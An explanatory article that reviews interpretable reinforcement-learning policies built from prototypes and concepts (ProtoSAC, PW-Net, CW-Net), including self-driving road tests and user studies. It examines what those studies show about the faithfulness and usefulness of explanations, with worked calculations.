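ProtoSAC has no such gap between imitator and agent, because its prototypes are part of the policy from the start. It builds on Soft Actor-Critic, the standard algorithm for continuous actions. *This State Looks Like That*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, reports that ProtoSAC performs as well as Soft Actor-Critic on eight tasks, from balancing a pendulum to landing a lunar module.

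Equal reward means something slightly different for ProtoSAC than for PW-Net. A good score for PW-Net shows that it copied a good policy well enough. ProtoSAC has to learn good behaviour itself, so its result suggests that the restriction to prototypes did not hinder learning.

Mixing action distributions, as ProtoSAC does, may also handle conflicts better than adding up scores, as PW-Net does. If an obstacle lies straight ahead and the situation equally resembles a prototype for steering left and one for steering right, PW-Net's two scores cancel and the car drives into the obstacle. An agent that samples from a mixture of the two distributions would usually steer to one side.

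### When concepts merge situations that need different actions

Methods that use concepts must similarly choose which concepts to include. In *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) use only yes-or-no concepts and propose that a concept matters if leaving it out would make the policy confuse situations that call for different actions.

Their small example has four positions in a ring, numbered 1 to 4. An agent earns one point for each step it spends at position 1 or 3, and nothing at 2 or 4. At each step it can stay or move one place in either direction. Suppose the policy may use only one concept. With "the position is even", the agent can move when the concept is true and stay when it is false, which is ideal at every position. "The position is divisible by three" is true only at position 3, so positions 1, 2 and 4 become indistinguishable.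 The agent should stay at position 1 and move from the other two, but it has to do the same thing at all three, so the best it can do is move until it reaches position 3.

Raman and colleagues give average rewards of 9.5 for the first concept and 9.1 for the second. A discount of 0.9, which makes each point worth 10% less for every step of delay, reproduces these figures:

| Starting position | Policy that sees "even" | Policy that sees "divisible by three" |
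|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.10 |
| 2 | 9.00 | 9.00 |
| 3 | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 4 | 9.00 | 8.19 |
| Average | 9.50 | 9.07 |

More training cannot fix the second policy, because its input lacks the information it needs. A yes-or-no version of CW-Net's "traffic light" concept would have the same problem on a real road, since it would not distinguish red lights from green ones.

Raman and colleagues turn this idea into a guarantee. Let *ε* be the largest difference, between any two merged situations, in the long-run value of taking the same action. If *γ* is the discount, the policy loses at most

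$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

compared with the best possible policy. In the ring, "even" has an *ε* of zero, so the formula correctly promises no loss. For "divisible by three", *ε* is 1.9, from the difference between staying at position 1 and staying at position 2. The formula then allows a loss of 380, while the actual loss is never more than 0.9. The guarantee is therefore most useful when a set of concepts merges almost nothing that matters.

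Their algorithm searches a larger list for the concepts that best keep such situations apart. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including insulin dosing, and kept a quarter of the concepts each time. When the policy received correct concept values, the algorithm's selection did better than random selection and two simple ranking methods in four tasks. How much the choice of concepts mattered depended on the task. The algorithm's advantage over the best of these alternatives was 159% in CartPole, a pole-balancing task, but only 5% in the video game Boxing. Its selection did poorly in Pong.

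Performance also depends on the accuracy of the concept values. On a scale from 0 to 100, CartPole policies scored 77 with three concepts and 95% accuracy, but no more than 43 with 85% accuracy. CW-Net's concepts were much less accurate, but this did not hurt its driving scores. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the contrast fits the earlier suspicion of concept leakage. Raman and colleagues' policies receive only a yes or no for each concept, so they cannot use small differences in its value.

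Good selection also made human corrections more effective. When the researchers weakened the policies and then corrected a random half of the concept values, the algorithm's selections gave the highest reward in all four tasks tested, by 87% in a maze task and by 0.5% in Boxing. All these policies were trained from the start to act on concepts, so the results apply only by analogy to wrappers on a frozen encoder.

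### What equal reward proves

Equal reward shows that a few similarity scores were enough to act well in these tasks. This result is useful because engineers would have little reason to adopt a wrapper that made their policy noticeably worse. But the tasks are small and the tests used the same environments that supplied the training data, so the result is limited.

As with CW-Net's driving scores, equal reward does not show that two policies behave alike. In Borzillo and colleagues' results, Shared-PW-Net's error in Car Racing is seven times PW-Net's, yet its reward is slightly higher. Their two versions with jointly learned prototypes earn the same reward, although their errors differ by a factor of more than 100. One reason may be that the simulator limits extreme accelerator values, so errors beyond the limit have no further effect on the car. In Pong, the six available actions only move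 the paddle up or down, so some disagreements are harmless. Others may be harmful, and an average over 30 games could hide them.

Reward is even less informative about the explanation. If the projections connected the right situations to the right actions, the reward would be the same even if the pictures beside them misled every user. Agreement with the black-box policy is a stricter test than reward, especially at moments when the action changes, but it also measures only the actions.

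### Would random examples do as well?

Researchers could test whether the human choice of prototypes contributes to performance by retraining PW-Net with examples that nobody had chosen. One version could use random situations in which the black-box policy took the right action, and another could use mismatched examples, such as a right-hand bend for "turn left". Neither Vamshi and Yang nor Borzillo and colleagues report such a test. The readme of PW-Net's code on Ecosyste.ms lists scripts for k-means, PW-Net\* and PW-Net, but none for random examples.

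PW-Net's formula gives some idea of what would happen. Training can reshape each projection almost freely, but it can't change the maximum score given when the current situation is the stored example itself. In the paddle game, a random moment at which the policy moved up would therefore be a good prototype for "up", because the maximum score pushes the paddle in the right direction there and the projection can learn the rest. If the prototype for "down" showed the ball high on the screen, the paddle would tend to move the wrong way each time that moment recurred. A multi-layer projection might confine the error to situations very close to the example, but a linear one would be less able to.

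Random examples with the right action should therefore reduce the reward only slightly, and mismatched ones should reduce it more. Existing results are broadly consistent with the first half of this prediction. Surveyed examples, canonical actions or class means, and automatically selected situations all produced wrapped policies close to the black-box policy. Borzillo and colleagues also started Shared-PW-Net from random numbers instead of cluster centres. In Car Racing, this made almost no difference with six prototypes (219.05 against 219.35) but lowered the reward to 211.48 with four. In Pong, the random start was better in two of the four settings. However, training then moved these prototypes to more suitable places, so the experiment tested random starting points rather than random examples.

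By contrast, Vamshi and Yang's checks on their own settings suggest that some automatically selected prototypes work better than others, even if people are not needed to find the good ones. Several of these settings affect only the search for prototypes, and changing them raised or lowered the reward in both Bipedal Walker and Pong. For example, the reward fell in both tasks when they used patches with more dimensions.

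A direct test would compare surveyed, random and mismatched examples on reward, agreement with the black-box policy, and how well people predict the policy's actions. If random examples with the right action earned the same reward, the survey would be useful only for helping people understand the policy, which was its main purpose. If mismatched examples did equally well, the problem would be much more serious, because a prototype's picture would have no dependable connection to the action it is supposed to explain.

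## Road tests in a self-driving car

On a road, people can test an explanation by changing something in front of the car and driving up to the same spot again. Kenny and colleagues did this with CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready to take over if the car made a mistake. A screen showed the car's planned trajectory and a percentage for each concept, and updated both as the car drove.

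The researchers chose an experimental planner partly because it was likely to surprise people. This suits a test of explanations, since an explanation cannot correct a driver's beliefs if the car always does what the driver expects. But it also means nobody can use these tests to estimate how often a commercial robotaxi would behave oddly or how often its passengers would need an explanation.

### Which tests took place where

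The published accounts differ on where the car drove. MIT News says the road tests took place on a private track. Tomov writes that the team collected data on a private test track and on public roads around Las Vegas, under a heading that mentions the Las Vegas Strip. A reader could easily conclude that CW-Net had steered a car through city traffic.

According to *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, an article in the AI newsletter The Rundown, a person was driving the car manually during the public-road recordings, which the researchers later showed to participants in an online study. The three incidents described below, in which the car was driving itself, happened on the closed course.

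On the track, the car normally follows the trajectory the planner chooses, so a driver can compare the concepts with what the car does next. In a recording of manual driving, the car follows the human driver's decisions, so the concepts can only relate to a trajectory that the planner would have chosen.

On a closed course, researchers can also repeat an approach under nearly the same conditions and remove a suspected cause, neither of which is practical in traffic. But because they decide what is on the road, the car encounters much less variety than it would in a city.

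### Stops near a pick-up zone

In the first incident, the car kept stopping near a passenger pickup zone. The stops puzzled the researchers, according to *Autonomní auto podivně zabrzdilo u kuželu*, a report on the *Nature* article by the Czech news portal Centrum.cz. The zone was an obvious possible cause, because a robotaxi has good reason to stop in one.

The screen showed a high value for "close to another vehicle", and parked cars were nearby. The driver then moved the car farther from them. The value fell, and the car drove on.

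The explanation was useful because it identified something the driver could change. The percentage also immediately showed the driver whether the new position made a difference.

The test is weaker evidence about why the car stopped. Moving the car changed its distance from the parked cars, but also its position relative to the kerb, the lane and the pick-up zone. If the planner had been responding to the zone, a large enough move could also have made the car drive on. A better test would leave the robotaxi in place and move the parked cars. If it then drove on, the zone could not fully explain the stop.

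The parallel variant of CW-Net was running during this incident, so the original reward layer chose the trajectory and the concept "close to another vehicle" had no influence on it. The change of position must have caused both the fall in the concept's value and the car's departure. The explanation could still be correct, since the original planner may well have stopped because of the parked cars. But the incident is not evidence of causal faithfulness, because the parallel variant is not causally faithful.

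The parallel variant made the result more useful in one way, because anything the driver learned about when the car stops applies directly to Motional's planner. The incident also suggests that a driver can benefit from a display that only explains the driving, but one success isn't enough to tell how often such a display would show the wrong cause.

### The traffic cone

In the second incident, the car repeatedly braked near a traffic cone, and the driver assumed the cone was the reason. The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked as the car braked, although no stopped vehicle was there. When the researchers removed the cone and let the car approach again, it braked in the same place.

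This test shows that the car did not need the cone to stop, which refutes the driver's belief at least in that sense. It does not show that the planner was reacting to an imaginary vehicle, because other features of the place could have had the same effect, such as a map error or an object that the perception system wrongly reported.

Suppose that, before the test, an engineer gives the cone a 60% chance of being the cause, an imaginary stopped vehicle 20%, and some other feature of the place 20%. If the cone is the cause, the car has only a 5% chance of braking once the cone is gone. Under either of the other explanations, the chance is 95%. When the car brakes again, the probability of the cone falls to 7%, and the other two rise to 46% each. The test makes the cone an unlikely cause, but it doesn't help the engineer choose between the other two explanations, because braking was equally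 likely under both.

The concept value is therefore the only reason to prefer the imaginary vehicle as an explanation. Tomov treats that value as decisive, writing that the display "revealed the truth" and that the planner was "hallucinating" a stopped vehicle based on its training data. The peak in the concept value supports this account, particularly if CW-Net proper was driving the car, because its reward layer can only use concept values. But there are two reasons for caution.

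The value for "approaching stopped vehicle" may have risen because the car was braking. The screen shows the values for the chosen trajectory, and in the training data, drivers who approached stopped vehicles must often have braked. If the classifier learned to give braking trajectories a higher value for this concept, the value would jump whenever the planner chose to brake, whatever the reason. An engineer could check this by looking at the trajectories that the planner rejected. If the value was high even for trajectories in which the car kept its speed, something in the scene must have raised it.

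The other reason is that the planner can only choose from the trajectories it is offered. Kenny and colleagues describe a fourth case, which they left out of their main results, in which the trajectory generator caused the braking, not the concept. If every candidate slows down, the car will slow down whichever one scores highest. The display would still show concept values for the chosen trajectory, and a driver could easily mistake one of them for the reason for braking. For the cone, engineers could rule this out by checking whether the generator had also proposed a trajectory that continued past the spot.

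It is also unclear whether the fault was in the original planner or in the wrapper. CW-Net's classifier makes many false detections on held-out scenes, and in CW-Net itself these can affect the driving. The car might have braked because the new classifier wrongly detected a stopped vehicle, while the original reward layer, given the same latent representation, would have kept the car moving. Engineers could find out whether to repair the planner or the wrapper by letting the original planner approach the same spot.

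The driver learned something even though the cause remained uncertain. Someone who accepted the concept explanation would have correctly expected the car to stop again after the cone was removed, while someone who blamed the cone would have expected it to drive on. But anyone who attributed the stop to the place rather than the cone would also have predicted the second stop, without assuming that the planner had detected a vehicle. Tomov adds that the explanation helped the researchers eventually resolve the problem, but does not describe the repair. If the repair had removed the false stopped-vehicle reading and the braking together, it would be better evidence for the explanation than the removal of the cone.

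### The cyclist

In the third incident, the car stopped whenever it approached a cyclist, which looked like good driving. The driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account, but the concept "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%.

The researchers could not find the cause with a test like removing the cone, because without the cyclist the car would presumably have driven on, whichever of its systems had been responsible for stopping. They had to examine the car's software afterwards. As The Rundown explains, the perception system had detected the cyclist, but the experimental planner was not configured to receive information about cyclists. The planner's trajectories were unsafe, and a separate, rule-based backup system overrode them and braked.

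This analysis is much stronger evidence than the reading on the screen, because neither the original planner nor the wrapped one can respond to a cyclist it receives no information about. The reading came from the concept that had almost completely failed its held-out test.

CW-Net's display showed a value below 1% for one concept, which gave the driver a reason for suspicion, and the researchers' later work showed that the suspicion was correct. That value could not show that the configuration was faulty or that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have caused a collision, so MIT News overstates the result when it reports that CW-Net's explanations revealed both. The same screen may have given a more direct warning. If it showed the planner's own trajectory rather than the emergency stop that replaced it, the driver could have seen a path that did not stop for the cyclist.

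The missing input was also a configuration issue, which an engineer who knew the planner could in principle have found without any explanation of its neural network. The driver did not have that knowledge, and the reading was valuable to someone in that position because it cast doubt on a belief that the car's behaviour seemed to confirm at every approach.

### How the driver's behaviour changed

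According to Tomov, the safety driver became more cautious around the cyclist after noticing the low value. This is the clearest report from the road tests of an explanation changing what someone did as well as what they believed. Tomov describes the change only in general terms and doesn't say, for instance, how much earlier the driver was prepared to brake. MIT News says a driver with this knowledge could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner.

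The caution was justified because the driver had overestimated how many systems were protecting the cyclist. The planner did not respond to cyclists, so if the backup had failed, only the driver could have stopped the car.

A simple calculation shows why it helps to know this in advance. A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second. A planner that brakes comfortably, at 1.5 metres per second squared, has to begin about 23 metres before the stopping point. An emergency stop at 5 metres per second squared takes about 7 metres. A driver who needs one second to react covers another 8 metres in that time, so the driver must decide to intervene at least 15 metres away.

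A driver who trusts the planner sees nothing wrong until the car passes the 23-metre mark without slowing. The last chance to act comes 8 metres later, which leaves about one second to notice the problem and decide that it is real. A driver who already knows that the planner ignores cyclists can start braking long before that. (The speed and the braking rates are illustrative, not measurements from the track.)

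If the planner had handled cyclists well, the driver's caution would have been unnecessary, but the driver would have lost only some time and comfort. A false high value would be much more dangerous, because a driver might then rely on a planner that had not taken the cyclist into account. In the road test, the display could only have erred by showing too low a value, which is the safer error. Other concepts produce many false reports, so a driver should not relax because of a high percentage.

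The road tests also had no comparison driver who made the same approaches without the concept display. Someone who repeatedly watches a car stop late and hard in front of a cyclist might become wary even without the display, and a driver who knows that researchers are studying the explanations may pay them unusual attention. The online replays of these incidents address this problem by comparing people with and without explanations, but those people don't have to control a moving car.

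### How much three incidents can support

The road tests show that CW-Net can run in a real car and produce concept values fast enough to keep up with the car's driving. They also show that the values can lead a driver to doubt a natural but mistaken explanation, and can suggest what to test next. One good example is enough to support each of these claims.

The three incidents are weak evidence of how often the explanations help. Even if the incidents were a random sample and the explanation was helpful in all of them, the true rate of success could be as low as 37%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of three successes in a row (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). If the omitted fourth case counts as a failure, the same kind of calculation lowers the figure to 25%. Both lower limits are too high, because the incidents were not a random sample. Kenny and colleagues chose them for what they illustrate,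 from tests with a planner that they expected to surprise people.

The incidents also did not all test the same system. The first used the parallel variant, and the cyclist test needed a different concept list from the other two incidents, so there may be only one incident for each combination of variant and concept list. The display was useful in all three, which is encouraging, but no combination has been shown to work twice.

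The number of drivers was also small. MIT News mentions "safety drivers" in its introduction but a single safety driver when it describes the tests, and Tomov also mentions one experienced operator. Such an operator knows how automated cars tend to fail and is paid to watch for trouble. An ordinary passenger might ignore a value of 1% for "close to cyclist", or might never look at the screen while the car was stopping as it should.

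Kenny and colleagues accept several of these limits. According to The Rundown, they describe CW-Net on their project page as a proof of concept that they tested in limited scenarios and with one type of planner. The Rundown adds that nobody has established whether the system reduces crashes. Researchers would need far more driving to find out, since even an unreliable car has few crashes on a closed course with a safety driver on board.

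### Reading percentages at the wheel

Kenny and colleagues also report that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities, and they warn that the interface of a production car must not distract people. This could be a serious obstacle, because a safety driver is most likely to want an explanation when the road needs the most attention.

Research on ordinary driving gives some idea of the risk. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study by Klauer and colleagues, which found that glances of more than two seconds away from the road, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. At 30 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in two seconds. In the calculation above, the driver had only 8 metres to notice that the planner was not braking for the cyclist, so a driver who looked at the percentages for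 that long could miss the chance to intervene.

The comparison is inexact because Klauer and colleagues studied people who were driving the car themselves. A self-driving car keeps steering while its safety driver looks at a screen. But the safety driver is there in case the car makes a mistake, and cannot know in advance when it will.

To reduce the distraction for the driver, a second person in the car could watch the screen, or engineers could study the recorded concept values after the drive. Either would have been enough to find the pattern in the cone incident. A simpler display, such as one showing only the concept with the highest value, would help a driver who is alone. This would have worked for the parked cars and the cone, where the relevant value was high. But in the cyclist test, the only sign of trouble was a value below 1%, which such a display would leave out. To keep that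 warning, the software would have to compare the concept values with what the perception system had detected, and alert the driver when there was a cyclist ahead but the cyclist concept had a very low value.

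## Studies with people: can they predict the policy?

In the road tests, no driver made the same approaches without the concept display, so it is hard to tell how much of the driver's caution came from the display. Studies with people can include the missing comparison by giving one group an explanation and another group something else, then asking both groups the same question. The meaning of the result depends largely on which question they ask.

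In the traffic cone incident, for example, researchers could ask people whether the car braked because of the cone, which would show which explanation they agree with. Researchers could also ask whether the car will brake at the same spot once the cone is gone. This measures prediction, and they can check the answers against the road test. Someone who blames a map error would predict the second stop correctly while rejecting the explanation on the screen, and someone who accepts that explanation might still not know when the car will brake next.

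The main studies of wrappers differ in what they measured and in what the comparison group received.

| Study | Explanation | Comparison | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenny and colleagues, PW-Net | Human-chosen prototypes | Standard explanation methods; black-box policy | Trust calibration and task performance |
| Vamshi and Yang | Automatically chosen prototypes | Text without an explanation | Predicted safety |
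| Kenny and colleagues, CW-Net preprint | Concepts | Generic explanation | Agreement with the driver's belief |
| *Nature* article, as reported by The Rundown | Concepts | Speed and steering information | Predicted behaviour |

### Trust that follows performance

In the first PW-Net paper, Kenny and colleagues ran a user study in the racing task. They report that PW-Net led to better trust calibration and task performance than standard explanation methods or a black-box policy. In the abstract, they present this as their most important result, ahead of the finding that the wrapper does not reduce performance.

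Trust is well calibrated if people trust a policy when it is about to succeed and distrust it when it is about to fail. In an invented example, two groups rate a car's safety from 1 to 5. The first group's ratings average 4.6 before safe drives and 4.2 before crashes, and the second group's average 4.4 and 2.8. The second group trusts the car less overall, but its trust is better calibrated because its ratings drop by 1.6 points before crashes, compared with 0.4 for the first group. An explanation that simply made people trust the car more would not improve calibration.

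The study's comparison with other explanation methods is a strength because any explanation might make people look at the road more carefully. Comparing prototypes only with a black-box policy could not separate that effect from the benefit of the prototypes. Vamshi and Yang describe the study as evidence that human-chosen prototypes help people predict both successes and failures. Predicting both is harder than predicting failures alone, because someone who distrusted the car in every scene would also expect every crash.

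A study with people can show whether they benefit from the explanations they see, but not whether those explanations are causally faithful. Participants in the PW-Net study would presumably have given the same answers if a separate program had produced the same display.

### Predicting failures on altered roads

Vamshi and Yang tested whether automatically chosen prototypes also help people anticipate what the racing car will do. They recruited two groups of 25 people. One group saw the prototype images. The other group instead read that the car had learned to complete the track as fast as possible from "millions of simulations", but that no explanation was available.

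Both groups judged the same 20 scenes. The car drove safely in all ten scenes from the standard racing environment and failed in all ten from a modified version with red obstacles and new types of road. Participants saw the car's current situation and predicted on a five-point scale whether it would drive safely.

The two groups rated the familiar scenes similarly. In the altered scenes, the comparison group tended to overestimate the car's safety, while the prototype group gave lower, more accurate ratings. Since the groups agreed about the familiar scenes, the prototypes had not just made people more pessimistic in general.

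However, participants could have done well without understanding the policy at all. The scenes were distributed as follows:

| | Car drives safely | Car fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar scene | 10 | 0 |
| Altered scene | 0 | 10 |

A participant who followed the rule "unfamiliar means unsafe" would have been right in all 20 scenes. The prototype images made this rule easier to apply because they showed what the standard environment looks like. Someone who had seen several pictures of ordinary track and then saw a red obstacle had good reason to expect the scene to be unsafe, regardless of how the policy used the pictures. Participants in the comparison group had only text, so they may not have known which scenes were unusual.

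With five scenes in each of the four cells, the same rule would be right in only 10 of 20. To do better, participants would have to recognise altered scenes that the car can handle and familiar ones that it cannot. It would also help to add a third group that sees random pictures of the standard track, without actions. If this group did as well as the prototype group, the benefit would come from knowing what is familiar.

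The impressive-sounding phrase "millions of simulations" may also have raised the comparison group's safety ratings, if no other group read it. Because the groups differed in both the pictures and the text, the study doesn't support Vamshi and Yang's claim that their design "isolates the contribution of prototypes".

Their paper describes the difference between the groups without reporting a statistical test. A rough formula gives the smallest difference that a comparison of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level:

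$$d_{\min} \approx 2.8\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

Here *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the group sizes, and *d* is the difference between the group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers vary. For two groups of 25, the result is 0.79, usually considered a large effect, so the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The 250 ratings that each group gave to the altered scenes are not independent, since they came from 25 people rating the same ten scenes.

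It is also unclear which policy's failures the participants were predicting. In describing the models, Vamshi and Yang say they ran the pre-trained black-box policy in both the familiar and the altered settings. But the prototypes belong to the wrapped policy, which learned to copy the black-box policy on familiar roads, so the two could fail in different places on a road with red obstacles. If the black-box policy was driving, the study shows that pictures from the wrapper helped people anticipate another policy's failures. This would be useful, but it would not show that people understood how the wrapper uses its prototypes.

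Vamshi and Yang also asked participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how well each prototype represented its action. The automatic and human-chosen prototypes received similar ratings for accelerating, but participants slightly preferred the human-chosen ones for the other actions. Vamshi and Yang call the differences marginal and conclude that their method is about as interpretable as the original.

That conclusion is reasonable if "interpretable" means that people recognise the action in the picture. But the study did not show that the pictures are equally good for predicting what the car will do, because neither group made its predictions with human-chosen prototypes. A slightly less typical picture of braking might even be more informative, for instance by showing an unexpected situation in which the car brakes. To compare the two kinds of prototype, a study would need a separate group making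 predictions with each.

### Replaying the driver's mistakes

The CW-Net preprint includes an online study with 120 participants, based on the three incidents from the road tests. Kenny and colleagues recreated the main events of each incident and divided participants into two groups. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic explanation so that both had a similar amount to take in. Participants then rated how much they agreed with the safety driver's initial belief, for example that the car had stopped because of the cone.

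On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's explanation and 5.46 in the comparison group. The standard deviations were 1.63 and 0.89. For groups of equal size, the effect is

$$d = \frac{5.46-3.37}{\sqrt{(1.63^2+0.89^2)/2}} = \frac{2.09}{1.31} \approx 1.59$$

which matches the reported 1.58 apart from rounding. This is a very large effect, and chance is an unlikely explanation for it (*p* < 0.001). With 60 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about 1.6 to 2.6 points.

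The explanation did not convince everyone. A rating of 4 is the middle of the scale, so on average the explained group disagreed only slightly with the driver's belief. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of that group still leaned towards the belief, compared with about 95% of the comparison group. The explained group's ratings also varied much more, perhaps because some people accepted the display and others preferred the driver's more natural account.

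The size of the effect depends partly on the comparison, a generic explanation that gave people no reason to doubt the driver's plausible beliefs. Someone who sees a car stop beside a cone and learns nothing else will probably blame the cone. A group that received a competing explanation, such as a possible error in the map, might also have agreed less with the driver. Including such a group would show how much of the effect came from CW-Net's particular explanation and how much from having any alternative to consider.

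A more basic limitation is that agreement does not show whether people can tell a correct explanation from a wrong one. In all three incidents, Kenny and colleagues treated the display as right and the driver as mistaken, so a person who believed every explanation would have received the best possible score. If the cone really had made the car stop but the display still showed a high value for "approaching stopped vehicle", people who trusted the display would again have disagreed with the driver, but this time they would have been wrong.

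The driver was also not clearly mistaken in every incident. The test near the pick-up zone did not rule out the zone as a cause, so participants who still blamed it may have been right. The result also excludes the fourth case from the road tests, where the concept display could have misled people.

Kenny and colleagues conclude that the explanations support "mental model alignment across the population". But the study measured only people's beliefs about why the car acted, not what they expected it to do next. Kenny and colleagues could have measured those expectations with the same material by stopping the cone recording before the second approach and asking whether the car would brake. The answers could be checked against what the car did, whether or not participants believed the display.

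The preprint presents the online study as confirmation that the results from the road are statistically significant. The study does confirm that the explanations change many people's opinions about these incidents, but it can't show that they change how people drive, because online participants had no car to control. The preprint's evidence on behaviour comes from a single safety driver, who chose the speed at which to switch on self-driving mode as the car approached the cyclist. After noticing the low concept value, the driver gradually began switching it on at lower speeds.

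### Predicting the car with concepts on the screen

The studies in the *Nature* article come closer to measuring prediction. According to The Rundown, one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. Another, on situational awareness, analysed data from 99 participants who passed attention checks. It compared CW-Net's concepts with information about the car's speed and steering, and participants predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, including during surprising events. MIT News calls the improvement significant but does not give its size. It also says the studies used driving situations recorded in Las Vegas.

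The result for surprising events is especially valuable because a small rise in overall accuracy could come entirely from clips in which nothing was at stake.

Speed and steering information is also a more demanding comparison than a generic explanation, because both groups receive relevant information about the car. The concept group's advantage therefore cannot come merely from having something to read. But concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle" also direct people's attention to something outside the car, which speed and steering information does not. A caption that pointed out the same vehicle might help just as much, even if it came from a program with no connection to the planner.

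To separate these possibilities, researchers could give another group a list of the objects the perception system detected. In most scenes, this list and the concept display would probably lead people to similar predictions. In the cyclist test, however, the list would include the cyclist while the concept value stayed below 1%. A person with only the list would expect the planner to stop, while a person with the concept display would have a reason to doubt it. If the concept group predicted better in scenes like this, people would be learning something about the planner from the display that they could not learn from a good description of the road.

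The small number of experts makes them hard to compare with non-experts. By the formula above, a comparison between groups of nine and 30 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were at least 1.06 standard deviations. Finding no difference would therefore be weak evidence that experts and non-experts benefit equally. In the larger study, a comparison between two groups of about 50 could reliably detect a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, and a design in which each person saw both displays could detect a smaller one.

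The public-road recordings show manual driving, so the correct answer to a question about what happens next could be either what the recorded car did or the trajectory the planner would have chosen. If it was what the recorded car did, participants were predicting a human driver, and the concepts may have helped by drawing attention to whatever that driver was about to react to. Participants were predicting the policy only if the correct answer was the planner's trajectory.

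The two answers will often agree because the planner learned from human driving. They are most likely to differ when the planner behaves strangely, which is also when a safety driver needs to predict it. Recordings of the planner driving by itself, like those from the closed course, avoid this ambiguity.

People can also learn to predict a policy without understanding its reasons. In the road tests, Kenny and colleagues found that when the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" rose above 50%, the car tended to slow down. A participant could learn to expect braking whenever the value was high. The prediction would be good even if the value had risen because the planner had already chosen a braking trajectory.

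Such a warning may be enough for a passenger, but an engineer who wants to repair the planner needs to know whether the concept caused the braking, and better predictions alone cannot show that. The evidence of understanding would be stronger if people could also predict what would happen after a change they had not seen before, such as the removal of a parked car.

### When the explanation is wrong

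Research on image classifiers gives a reason to worry about how people respond to wrong explanations. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2022) reports studies of several explanation methods, including the prototype network ProtoPNet, with nearly 1,000 participants. In one task, participants saw a classifier's prediction with an explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for several possible answers and tried to pick the right one.

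The explanations led people to trust even wrong predictions, and did not help them enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones. The second task is useful because participants can't simply agree with whatever is on the screen. Every answer comes with an explanation, so they have to find a reason to prefer one. A similar test for PW-Net could show participants a driving scene with several actions, each beside its closest prototype, and ask which action the car is about to take.

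The results of *HIVE* may not transfer directly to driving. Some of its images showed birds, and most people cannot check whether a stored bird and a new one belong to the same species, but many know enough about driving to notice when a display reports a stopped vehicle on an empty road. In a simulated driving study with 232 participants, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) examined how such errors in a self-driving car's explanations affected people's comfort in relying on the car, wish for control, confidence in the car's ability and satisfaction with the explanations. The errors had a negative effect, so people do not accept every explanation a car gives them.

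This is encouraging if a wrong explanation reflects a fault in the planner. If the planner was reacting to an imaginary vehicle in the cone incident, a passenger would have been right to lose confidence in the car. With the parallel variant, however, the display could report an imaginary vehicle while the planner worked correctly, and the passenger would lose confidence for no good reason.

Other errors are much harder to notice. Suppose a car slows down for a pedestrian while a vehicle is also stopped ahead, and the display shows 90% for the vehicle. The explanation is plausible because the vehicle is there and is a good reason to slow down. The passenger may expect the car to slow down for the next pedestrian too, or may wrongly conclude that it pays attention only to vehicles. *HIVE* gives more reason to worry about this kind of error than about an obviously false report, because people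 have no reason to question a plausible explanation.

Checking for such mistakes also requires knowledge that participants usually lack. They can look for a stopped vehicle, but they cannot see how much it contributed to the planner's choice. To test this, researchers would need cases where they already know the cause, for example from changing one concept value while keeping the scene the same.

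### Explanations that help people do the task

Researchers can also judge an explanation by whether it helps people get better at the task themselves. *State2Explanation* (Das, Chernova and Kim, 2023) presents a method that learns to match an agent's situation and action with a written explanation based on concepts. In tests on the board game Connect 4 and on Lunar Lander, the explanations helped people perform the task better. They also helped the agent learn faster by adding to its reward during training.

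The improvement in people's performance shows that they learned something useful from the explanations, but they could improve without being able to predict the agent. In Connect 4, for instance, a player who is told that a move blocks three pieces in a row can learn to look for such moves, even if the agent chose the move for a different reason. Good advice about the game can therefore improve people's performance without accurately describing the policy.

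Conversely, a faithful explanation of a policy's mistake may teach people nothing about how to drive or play well, but it can help them predict when the policy will make the same mistake again. A safety driver, for example, already knows how to drive and needs to know what the car will do. How well people predict the policy is therefore a better measure of a wrapper than how much they improve at the task, unless the wrapper is meant to teach.

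### Noticing in time

Together, the studies of wrappers have measured people's predictions, trust and agreement with a driver's belief, but none has tested whether an explanation helps people take control in time or whether people can detect a misleading one.

Intervention is harder than prediction. A participant asked to predict the next few seconds knows that something is worth predicting, but a safety driver may watch the road for an hour before a problem appears. A display that improves answers in an online study could still distract the driver when the problem appears.

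Researchers could test this safely in a driving simulator with a brake pedal. Only some participants would see the concept display, and a few failures would occur after long periods of normal driving. The researchers would record when each person braked, how often they braked too late and how often they braked unnecessarily. Counting unnecessary braking matters because a display that made people brake at every junction would also prevent many crashes.

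The same experiment could include wrong explanations. One group would see the correct concept values, another would sometimes see values from a different scene, and a third would see none. If the second group predicted the policy less accurately than the third on scenes with wrong values, the difference would show how much harm misleading values can do.

This harm has to be weighed against the benefit. Suppose that, compared with no display, a correct display raises the share of failures that people stop in time by 20 percentage points, and a misleading one lowers it by 40. If the display is right in 80% of failures, the average gain is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 40 = 8 points. If it is right in only 60%, there is an average loss of 4 points. These numbers are invented, and the studies of CW-Net do not provide real ones.
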